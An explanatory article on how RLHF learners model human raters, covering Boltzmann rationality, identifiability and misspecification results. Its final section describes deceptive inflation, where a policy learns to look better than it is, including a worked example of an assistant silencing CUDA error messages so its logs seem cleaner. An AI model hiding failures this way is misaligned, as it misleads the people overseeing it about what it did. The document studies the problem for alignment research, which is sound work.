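# How learning systems model their raters, and how raters distort feedback

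## What a learner assumes about its rater

Learning from feedback is a way to train AI systems for tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula. A person, or sometimes another automated system, judges what the AI did, for example by picking the better of two summaries, scoring an answer out of ten, or stopping a robot. Engineers then adjust the AI so that it does more of what earns good judgements. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama 2 and Claude among the models that developers have tuned with RLHF or a variant of it.

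The rater is whoever gives the judgements, and the learner is the system being trained. A judgement is only indirect evidence of what the rater wants. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that comparison labels differ from the labels in a mathematical dataset, because people produce them under instructions and time pressure and may reward a confident answer that is wrong. To infer the rater's values from a judgement, the learner needs an assumption about how values lead to judgements, called its rater model. An engineer may specify this model deliberately, or may adopt it unknowingly by using a standard training formula.

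### Feedback as evidence

Suppose a rater reads two summaries of the same article and picks the shorter one. The learner does not know whether she values brevity or detail, and initially assigns the two equal probability. If raters who value brevity pick the shorter summary 90% of the time and raters who value detail pick it 30% of the time, her choice is three times as likely if she values brevity, so the learner should now put 75% on brevity. If raters click in a hurry and the two figures are instead 55% and 45%, the same choice should move the learner only to 55%.

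The calculation is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{values}\mid\text{judgement})\;\propto\;P(\text{judgement}\mid\text{values})\;P(\text{values})$$

The factor $P(\text{values})$ is what the learner assumed about the values before the click. The factor $P(\text{judgement}\mid\text{values})$ is the rater model, and the learner cannot tell from the click whether the figures in it should be 90 and 30 or 55 and 45. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022) makes the general point that a learning method requires a model of how humans give feedback, whether the system learns from demonstrations, from "good" and "bad" signals or from comparisons.

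### RLHF in three steps

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to a set of prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt, and the team used the rankings to fit a reward model, a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to train the policy, the learner's rule for choosing answers. The policy produced answers, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm shifted the policy towards answers that scored well. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained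 this way to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Contractors don't judge anything during the final step. The policy learns from the reward model, so it also learns any errors in the reward model's estimate of what the contractors wanted.

The rater model comes in through the formula for fitting the scores. Each ranking breaks up into pairs, and for each pair the team minimised the loss

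$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability: it is 0.5 at zero and climbs towards 1 as the score difference grows. One can read the formula as plain engineering, a device for pushing preferred answers above rejected ones. But minus the logarithm of a probability is also what statisticians minimise when they look for the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. Minimising this loss is therefore the correct way to estimate the rater's values if she picks $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, and there is no general reason to expect it to be correct otherwise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the assumption as a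 binary logit, a standard model of choice between two options. Ouyang and colleagues give the score difference the same reading: it is the log odds that a labeller will prefer one answer to the other.

Five years earlier, Christiano, Leike and colleagues had spelled out the assumption in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and treated reward as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". They compared reward to Elo ratings in chess, since a difference in reward predicts which clip the person picks just as a difference in Elo points predicts who wins. They made two further assumptions about the rater. They added up reward over a clip without discounting later moments, which they note can be interpreted as assuming that the rater is indifferent to when things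 happen in it. They also assumed that 10% of answers are random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. For a reward difference of 5, the formula without random answers predicts that the rater picks the better clip 99.3% of the time. Including them lowers the prediction to 94.4%, and it can never exceed 95%. A contrary answer on an easy pair then counts as an accident rather than as strong evidence that the estimated reward is wrong.

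Methods that leave out the reward model still assume a model of the rater. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a family of methods, descended from direct preference optimisation (DPO), that train the policy directly on the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that DPO replaces the explicit reward difference with an implicit one and keeps the same assumptions about the rater.

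### The Boltzmann-rational rater

Written out in full, the assumption has one more number in it. Let the return $G$ be the total value of a whole course of behaviour, by the rater's true values. The probability that she prefers course A to course B is

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,G(A)-G(B)\,]\big)$$

Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper. AI researchers call a rater who follows it Boltzmann-rational, and $\beta$ her rationality coefficient. At $\beta=0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows her error rate approaches zero. In between, she makes most of her mistakes when the options are close in value. The table gives the probability that she picks the better option.

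| Gap in return | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

The learner has to read the table in reverse, inferring the reward gap from the win rate. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes fitting the loss as adjusting the reward model's predicted win rates until they align with the win rates in the data. If 73 judgements out of 100 favour A, the inferred gap is $\ln(0.73/0.27)/\beta$, or about $1/\beta$. A learner that assumes $\beta = 1$ therefore infers a gap of about 1, while one that assumes $\beta = 2$ infers about 0.5. Comparisons alone determine only the product of $\beta$ and the gap, which is why 73% appears twice in the table.

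An assumed coefficient that is off by the same factor everywhere often does no harm, because it scales every gap between rewards equally and leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. The error can matter when the reward is combined with a term that has its own scale. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, subtracted from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If all the rewards were halved and the penalty stayed the same, the policy would end up where doubling the penalty would have put it, closer to the starting model than the raters' judgements warranted.

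The InstructGPT loss has no rationality coefficient. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) point out that omitting the coefficient is the same as setting it to 1. They also tested how the setting affects a learner that has little feedback. In simulated grid navigation tasks, the learner weighed 1,000 candidate reward functions after only five pieces of feedback, and setting the coefficient too high did much more damage than setting it too low.

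Too high a coefficient makes the learner overconfident in the rater's mistakes, while too low a coefficient mainly makes it cautious. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but the rater picks B by mistake. If the learner is weighing the truth against the hypothesis that B is better by 1, the mistake multiplies the odds of the false hypothesis by $e^{\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when the coefficient $\beta$ is 1 and about 20 when it is 3. To calibrate the coefficient, the researchers give people a known reward, ask for feedback as if that were the goal, and fit the coefficient to the answers. With four known rewards and five answers on each, the simulated learner did about as well as one that had the true coefficient from the start.

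### What unlimited comparisons settle

Researchers call a quantity identifiable if unlimited feedback, read through the rater model, would determine it. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what is identifiable from several kinds of feedback. For a Boltzmann-rational rater who sees everything that happens, the argument is short. Enough judgements on one pair reveal the exact probability $P$ that she prefers A to B. The sigmoid never takes the same value twice, so the learner can invert it:

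$$G(A)-G(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If the learner measures the return of every course of behaviour relative to one reference course, it knows all the returns up to one shared constant. Adding a constant to every return shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. If the coefficient is unknown but fixed, the returns are also uncertain by a positive factor, which doesn't change the best policy either.

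The result depends on the rater making mistakes. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, $m$ and 3. One policy always delivers the middle outcome. Another delivers the worst or the best with equal chances, which is worth 1.5 on average. The first policy is better if $m$ is 2 and worse if $m$ is 1. A rater who never errs ranks the three outcomes identically in both cases, so the learner cannot work out from her comparisons of outcomes which policy to choose. A Boltzmann-rational rater with a coefficient of 1 picks the middle outcome over the worst 88% of the time if $m$ is 2 and 73% of the time if it is 1, so the learner can use her error rate to distinguish the two cases. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that noiseless comparisons convey only the order of returns, which is not enough to find the best policy where actions have uncertain results.

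They acknowledge that the result requires infinite data, with each pair judged repeatedly. It also requires errors of exactly the Boltzmann form, since many other kinds of error give no information about how much better one option is than the other. The rater must also see everything that happens, and Lang and colleagues show that a learner can infer the wrong return when the rater sees only part. InstructGPT's reward model had comparisons on about 33,000 prompts and had to generalise to all others, which theorems about unlimited comparisons don't cover.

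### Demonstrations, corrections and ratings

People also teach by showing, by pushing a robot's arm aside and by handing out marks. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, brought these under one scheme. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice $c$ from a set of options $C$, some of which the person may never have seen laid out. A grounding function $\psi$ translates each option into the behaviour it stands for. The person then chooses as a Boltzmann-rational rater would:

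$$P(c\mid r)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c))\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\beta\, r(\psi(c'))\big)}$$

When there are only two options and the grounding has nothing to translate, this reduces to the comparison formula. For a demonstration, the options are all the behaviours the person could have shown. For a push on a robot's arm, they are all the other pushes she could have given, and the grounding bends the robot's planned path smoothly through the new point. When a person switches a robot off, she chooses between stopping it and letting it carry on, so the robot learns that stopping was better than what it would have done next. Praise stands for what the robot did and punishment for what the person expected it to do, so a performance that earns praise in the first week may earn punishment in the fourth if her expectations have risen.

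Marks on a scale fit the formula above less well. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on six kinds of simulated feedback. They map every mark for a behaviour to that same behaviour, so the formula would make all ten marks on their scale equally probable, and the learner would learn nothing from a mark. To get information from marks, they separately assume that the mark equals the behaviour's value. They fit the reward model by squared error, which is the natural choice under a quite different rater model, where marks scatter around the true value in a bell curve.

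The scheme lets a learner pool evidence from different kinds of feedback. If the pieces of feedback are independent given the rater's values, the learner multiplies their probabilities together, using a separate coefficient for each kind. A wrong coefficient no longer cancels out here, because the coefficients set how much weight a demonstration gets relative to a comparison. Ghosal and colleagues found that demonstrations are more informative than comparisons when people act fairly rationally, and less informative when they act very erratically.

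Jeon and colleagues concede that a learner risks misreading a person's choice when the person didn't know about all the options. For example, a driver who demonstrates a long route may not know about the shortcut. A learner that counts the shortcut among her options will conclude that she dislikes it.

### From the rater's values to the policy

All these formulas simplify a longer process. The rater sees some of what the learner did, in the form of a text, a clip or a log. She forms a belief about what happened, judges it by what she values, and reports her judgment with more or less care. Engineers combine her reports with those of other raters, typically in a single reward model, and use the result to train a policy. The policy's behaviour then determines what raters see next, and may change what they believe or want.

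The usual comparison formula assumes that raters see and understand everything, share one fixed set of values, make random errors that become less frequent as the difference in value between the two options grows, and are unaffected by anything the learner does. Training adjusts only the values to fit the data, so when another assumption is false, it can account for the discrepancy only by changing its estimate of what raters value.

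## What happens when the rater model is wrong

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot infer both a rater's errors and her values from the same feedback without further assumptions, even if it knows exactly what she would do in every situation. Estimating both together is therefore not enough on its own to avoid a false assumption about the rater.

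### One choice, two opposite goals

Suppose a rater picks the shorter of two summaries 73% of the time. She may value brevity, with a gap in return of 1 and a rationality coefficient of 1. Or she may value detail, so that the gap is −1, and have a coefficient of −1, which means that she usually picks the summary she likes less. Comparisons reveal only the product of the two numbers, which stays the same when both signs flip:

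$$\sigma\big(\beta\,[G(A)-G(B)]\big)=\sigma\big((-\beta)\,[(-G(A))-(-G(B))]\big)$$

If the same flip applies to all her values, the two accounts predict the same choices on every pair of summaries. An unknown coefficient preserves the ranking of behaviours only if it is positive, and the learner can't tell from her choices whether it is.

Armstrong and Mindermann state the problem for behaviour of any kind. They call the process that turns a person's values into behaviour her planner, and it includes all her skills and biases. If $p$ is the planner and $R$ the reward function, the learner observes only the resulting policy $p(R)$. Now define a negated planner $-p$, which does with any reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward. Then

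$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)$$

so every account of a person has a twin in which she wants the opposite. In fact any reward function fits any behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the behaviour regardless. It follows that whatever policy the learner adopts, some reward function that fits the evidence would make its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) at least half as large as the worst regret possible.

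When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Negating both adds almost nothing to the program, so the true account and its negated twin are about equally simple. Some degenerate accounts are probably simpler than the true one. In one, the person wants nothing and merely behaves as she does. In another, she wants exactly the action she takes at each moment. A program for either needs little more than a description of her behaviour, whereas the true account must also specify which of her actions are mistakes and how bad they are. For instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers can affect how much they offer for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of their errors would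 have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true account is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they support this with qualitative arguments. Their results on simplicity also require a "reasonable" programming language, a term nobody has defined precisely.

When several explanations fit a rater's behaviour equally well, choosing between them requires assumptions that do not come from observation, about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The standard RLHF loss contains one, since its positive coefficient amounts to assuming that raters tend to pick what they value more.

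Opposite goals can explain the same action even if we assume, as seems safe, that hardly anyone systematically chooses what she dislikes. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls a bet by Bob, who has been playing very confidently. She may want money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the better hand. Calling makes sense under either goal, though the two are exact opposites here. Someone who could inspect the procedure in Alice's head might be able to tell which goal she has, if they knew what its parts represented. In practice, watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would settle the matter, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that anyone who interprets her behaviour this way is already relying on many normative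 assumptions. They think people agree about each other's motives because they share such assumptions.

### How much a small error costs

Even if raters are roughly rational, they still depart from the formula in smaller ways. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied whether a nearly correct model of a person yields nearly correct values in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a learner infers a reward function from a person's actions. The reward function has unknown parameters $\theta$, and the learner picks the $\theta$ under which its model of the person makes the observed actions most probable.

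KL divergence measures how far the learner's model of a rater is from the rater's true behaviour. It is the average, over the rater's actual choices, of the logarithm of the ratio between each choice's true probability and the probability the model assigns it. If a rater picks the better answer 73% of the time and the model predicts 88%, the divergence is about 0.083.

Their Theorem 2 shows that a learner can get a person's values badly wrong even when its model of that person is almost right. This holds for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations. However small a limit we set on the divergence between model and person, there is a possible person who stays within it in every situation and for every reward, and whose most likely actions are the observed ones, but for whom the learner's squared error in $\theta$ is more than half of the largest possible.

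The proof uses the fact that a probability density can have a very tall spike with almost no probability under it. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ represents whether she likes low numbers ($\theta$ near 0) or high ones ($\theta$ near 1). The learner sees one pick, very close to 1, and infers that she likes high numbers. She actually likes low numbers, but a quirk multiplies the probability density of her picks by a billion in a tiny interval around that pick. If the interval is narrow enough, she almost never picks from it, so her overall behaviour is nearly what the model predicts for somebody who likes low numbers.

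Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial because the person's bias affects exactly the actions in the recorded data. There is no reason to expect real biases to coincide with the actions a researcher happened to record, and a dataset of choices that a person almost never makes does not represent that person.

Their positive result, Theorem 3, requires an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to become less likely cannot become more likely again. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Formally, the logarithm of each action's probability must curve downwards, as a function of $\theta$, at a rate of at least some constant $c>0$. Then

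$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big]\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

where $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, $\pi^*$ and $\tilde\pi$ are the person's true behaviour and the learner's model of it, and the right-hand side averages over the situations $s$ she actually gets into. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

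With unlimited data, the learner minimises its average loss, which is minus the log-probability of the observed actions. At the true parameters, the loss exceeds its minimum by at most the divergence. If the true parameters are at distance $d$ from the learned ones, the loss there is also at least $cd^2/2$ above the minimum, because its curvature is at least $c$. So $d^2$ is at most $2/c$ times the divergence. This argument needs the curvature condition only for the assumed model, while Hong and colleagues also assume it for the person's true behaviour.

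The guarantee is useful only if $c is large enough. Suppose a learner assumes too high a coefficient for the 73% rater and so infers a gap of 0.5 when the true gap is 1. If the learner considers only gaps between −1 and 1, $c$ is 0.42 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.63, not far above the actual error of 0.5. If it considers gaps between −3 and 3, $c$ falls to about 0.01 and the bound allows an error of up to 4.1. $c$ is so much smaller because a rater almost always picks the better option when the gap is large, so the rater's choices give little information about its size.

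Log-concavity can also fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues give the example of a three-by-three grid where the best move from the centre is up when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They tested the relationship on small grids, where a simulated person can head past lava for a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer point worth 1, with a 30% chance of slipping on each move. Some simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping and so favoured the goal too much. Others were short-sighted and favoured the nearer reward. In both cases the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence. They found the same pattern in the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the player's intended landing spot. The pattern held both for players who misjudged the thrusters and for players who were still learning.

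They also recorded ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, and trained a network to imitate their pooled play. They then shifted the learner's model step by step from a near-perfect player towards this network. The learner's estimate of the landing site improved as its model shifted, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one unknown number in each of these tasks.

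### Which errors matter

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object that Hong and colleagues measure success by the distance between two reward functions, which is a poor guide to whether they lead to the same behaviour. Rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for brevity are nearly equal but rank all policies in opposite orders, and rewards of 1 and 1,000 rank them identically despite being far apart. They also note that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and that they leave open how often strong log-concavity holds.

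Their own measure first removes every difference between two reward functions that cannot affect the ranking of policies, including scale, and then measures the distance between what remains. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude from this measure that very mild errors in the model of the person can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

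The earlier paper *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines when a learner with unlimited demonstrations but a wrong model of the person can still identify the best policy, or rank all policies correctly. A learner that assumes the person is perfectly rational tolerates no error in that assumption. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann-rational still identifies the best policy as long as she takes the best actions most often and every other action at least sometimes, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. But to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about the rationality coefficient.

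Neither model is robust to a wrong discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward for each step she has to wait. Suppose someone can have 1 now or 3 in two steps. If she halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, the later reward is worth 0.75 to her, so she takes the 1. A learner that assumes she discounts by only 10% a step multiplies the later reward by 0.81, so it infers that this reward is less than about 1.23. If her impatience was a mistake she would want an assistant to correct, the learner has misread it as evidence that she values the later reward less. Skalse and Abate find this sensitivity surprising, since researchers usually choose the discount rate somewhat arbitrarily. Both models are also sensitive to wrong assumptions about how actions lead to outcomes.

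Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount rate causes a limited divergence. Their limit is very loose when people look far ahead. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, it is 500. Their experiments with short-sighted demonstrators turned out much better than that. Part of the explanation may be that Skalse and Abate require an exactly correct ranking and allow any reward function, and they acknowledge that their negative results can disappear when the possible rewards are restricted. For example, if the person cares about only one event, the discount rate doesn't affect which policy is best. A neural network that scores text can represent many different reward functions, so results from tasks with one unknown number are weak evidence about such a network.

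Even a small error in the inferred reward can have serious consequences if engineers use that reward somewhere new. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small differences between the true and the learned reward, so they prove nothing about how well the resulting policy performs.

### Fitting the rationality coefficient

The smallest fix keeps the Boltzmann formula and calibrates its coefficient separately for each kind of feedback. Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated demonstrators with three systematic biases. Short-sighted demonstrators undervalued later rewards, "extremal" ones attended mainly to the most intense moment of an experience, and optimists overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Calibration improved the inferred rewards for the first two but not for the optimists. In many cases, a learner that knew the exact bias did far better than the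 calibrated one.

The coefficient controls how often a person errs, and optimism determines the direction of the errors. Suppose an optimist takes a risky route 73% of the time, although a safe route is worth 1 more. Given enough demonstrations, a learner with any positive coefficient will conclude that the risky route is better, though it will need more demonstrations if the coefficient is lower.

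Ghosal and colleagues looked at why calibration worked for some biases. For short-sighted demonstrators, the best-fitting coefficient hardly changed from one reward function to another, so a value measured on a known goal carried over to an unknown one. For optimists it varied more, and under strong optimism the formula fitted the behaviour poorly for every reward function. When demonstrators were extremely short-sighted, the formula fitted their behaviour closely, but about equally well for every candidate reward, so the learner could no longer tell which was the true one.

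Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, who gave demonstrations through slippery controls and answered comparisons. Calibration helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the system chose which kind of feedback to request, since a learner that overrates people's demonstrations will keep requesting them. They acknowledge that calibrating people on an assigned goal may be difficult outside the laboratory.

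### Learning the errors from data

A more ambitious approach is to learn a person's biases without naming them in advance. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed doing this from demonstrations across similar tasks. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's group found this difficult without prior knowledge, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

A later version of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper describes a similar attempt, from a conference submission that was then anonymous, as a promising first try. The submission used a flexible model of the planner and two extra assumptions. One was that the person is close to noisily rational, so the planner model starts out that way and then adapts to fit her behaviour. This favours an account in which she mostly pursues her goals over its anti-rational counterpart. The other was that the learner has examples where the goal is known,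 which it can use for supervised learning of the planner. If researchers ask a rater to favour brevity and she picks the shorter summary, the anti-rational account predicted wrongly and the learner can discard it. The learner must still assume that she judges by her own values in the same way as by assigned ones, and it can't check this from her ordinary feedback.

Modeling the rater correctly would help a great deal. Hong and colleagues cite a finding by Chan, Critch and Dragan that a learner with the correct model of a person's type of irrationality can infer her reward better than if she were perfectly rational.

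### Getting raters to judge as the formula assumes

Engineers can also leave the formula alone and change how people give feedback. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this for comparisons between clips that show only part of a task, where it is unclear what a rater should compare.

The usual assumption is that she compares partial returns, the sums of the rewards inside each clip. An alternative is that she compares regret, meaning how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best ones available:

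$$\text{regret}(\text{clip})=\sum_t \big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected return from following the best policy from situation $s_t$ onwards, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the expected return from first taking the action $a_t$ shown in the clip and then following the best policy.

A delivery van loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a destination six moves away. In clip A it drives three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins. In clip B it drives three moves towards the destination. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so a rater who compares them, with a coefficient of 1, prefers A 88% of the time. But the van in A is now nine moves from its destination and can expect a total of 40 points, while the van in B can still reach the best possible total of 44. The regrets are therefore 4 and 0, and a rater who compares regret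 prefers B 98% of the time. If the learner assumes that she compares partial returns, it has to fit her preference using only the rewards within the clips. It may assign a negative reward to coins, or a positive reward to the squares B crosses.

When outcomes depend on chance, partial return and regret can disagree even about a complete episode. A clip in which someone wins the lottery has a high partial return, but also some regret if buying the ticket was a bad bet. A third model, change in expected return, adds the rewards in the clip to the change in expected future reward between its start and end. It is equivalent to regret when outcomes don't depend on chance, but it counts the lottery winner's luck in her favor. In earlier work, Knox and colleagues found that regret fits people's comparisons better than partial return does. The distinction mostly disappears for a language model that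 gives a single answer, but it could return as developers train such models on longer tasks.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught their subjects the scoring rules of a delivery game, then tried to get them to rate clips according to one of two preference models, partial return or regret. Some subjects saw each clip's partial return or regret on screen. Others learned to calculate it, then rated clips from either the same game or a new one. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The last column of the table gives the researchers' own qualitative assessment of how often the learned reward led to near-optimal play.

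| Change | Target model | People (changed / control) | Answers closer to target? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Values on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
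| Training, new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, chance events | Change in expected return | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New question, chance events | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Showing raters the values had a clear effect, but it requires a known reward function, which is what RLHF is supposed to find. Training raters is practical and worked well within one game. Regret training did not carry over to a new game, possibly because calculating regret tired people out. Subjects trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the control group's answers were already close to the regret model.

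Rewording the question takes little effort, but its effects were small and hard to predict. In the game with chance events, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by change in expected return, but it moved them significantly towards judging by regret.

People trained on partial return judged more as the formula assumes, yet the learner inferred a worse reward function from their answers than from untrained people's. The researchers attribute this to poor identifiability, meaning that partial-return comparisons can leave the reward undetermined even when raters follow the model. Training raters to fit the formula therefore helps only if the learner can recover their values from answers that fit it.

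The experiments also gave every subject a score to maximise. The researchers could therefore check the learned reward against a known answer, but they could not test whether such training would lead people judging by their own values to leave out things they care about. Judging by regret also takes more knowledge than judging by partial return, because raters have to know what the best move would have been. In the delivery game, the researchers had taught them the rules and shown them the whole map.

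## Raters who see only part of what happened or misunderstand it

Outside such experiments, raters seldom see everything that happened. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball while evaluators watched it on video. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts that the evaluators sometimes thought the hand was grasping the ball when it was only in front of the ball, and gave it good marks. A learner that assumes the evaluators saw correctly infers that people like to see a hand held in front of a ball. Given what the evaluators believed, it could infer that they like grasping. This requires a belief model, the part of a rater model that specifies what the rater thinks happened, given what she saw.

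### Judging by belief

Lang and colleagues build such a belief model into the comparison formula. Call everything that happened during a task its history $h$, and let $o$ be what the rater saw of it, such as a log file. Several histories may fit what she saw, and she gives each of them a probability $B(h\mid o)$. She values what she saw at the average return of these histories:

$$V(o)=\sum_h B(h\mid o)\,G(h),\qquad P(o\succ o')=\sigma\big(\beta\,[V(o)-V(o')]\big)$$

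This is the usual Boltzmann-rational rater, except that she compares expected returns under her beliefs. An ordinary learner leaves the beliefs out and fits its scores as if she had seen both histories in full. If each history always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons the learner recovers the apparent return

$$G_{\text{obs}}(h)=V\big(o(h)\big)$$

up to a constant. A policy trained on this score maximises how good its behaviour looks to the rater. Lang and colleagues show that the same happens under DPO, which has no separate reward model.

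Even a rater who reasons well will misread the logs of a policy that has learned to control what its logs show, if she expects ordinary behaviour. If she knew exactly which policy had produced the history, understood the environment perfectly and updated her beliefs by Bayes' rule, her estimates would be right on average and the problem would disappear, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

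For each history, the overestimate $E^+$ and underestimate $E^-$ are

$$E^+(h)=\max\big(0,\;G_{\text{obs}}(h)-G(h)\big),\qquad E^-(h)=\max\big(0,\;G(h)-G_{\text{obs}}(h)\big)$$

A bar over either symbol denotes its average over the histories a policy produces. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true return of policy $\pi$ and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ its average apparent return. Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour, both relative to a reference policy:

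- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average overestimate than the reference policy and also a higher apparent return.
- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimate than the reference policy but also a lower true return.

Deceptive inflation does not require any intention to deceive. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but the information isn't worth what the system gives up to provide it. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser reviewing last week's work, when 15 minutes would have been enough and the rest could have been spent planning what to do next.

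If ordinary RLHF produces a suboptimal policy, that policy must show at least one of the two relative to the best policy. Write $\pi^*$ for a policy that is best by true return but not by apparent return, and $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ for one that is best by apparent return but not by true return. For any policy, the apparent return exceeds the true return by the average overestimate minus the average underestimate:

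$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)-J(\pi)=\bar E^+(\pi)-\bar E^-(\pi)$$

Going from $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\text{obs}}$ raises the apparent return $J_{\text{obs}}$ and lowers the true return $J$, so the difference $J_{\text{obs}} - J$ increases. This difference equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the overestimate must rise, the underestimate must fall, or both. A higher overestimate together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and a lower underestimate together with a lower true return is overjustification.

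### Hidden errors and cluttered logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an assistant that has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics cards. The rater sees only the log. If the assistant installs CUDA normally and the installation fails, an error message appears in the log. The assistant can also install CUDA with a command that discards error messages, or skip CUDA.

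A failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth $-(5+r)$, where $r$ is the extra harm of hiding it. Skipping is worth 0. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater thinks there is a probability $q$, her suspicion, that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it skipped the installation. She therefore values the silent log at $-q(5+r)$ and a visible error at −5. Hiding errors looks better to her if

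$$q<\frac{5}{5+r}$$

With $r=5$ the threshold is 0.5. Suppose her suspicion is 0.2, the installation succeeds 80% of the time, and a success is worth 5 and always shows up in the log.

| Action | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Install, errors visible | 3 | 3 |
| Install, errors hidden | 2 | 3.6 |
| Skip | 0 | −2 |

Ordinary RLHF picks the second row. A hidden failure is worth −10, but the rater values the silent log at −2, so she overestimates each hidden failure by 8. Because failures happen a fifth of the time, the average overestimate is 1.6. Installing normally involves no overestimate, so choosing the second row is deceptive inflation.

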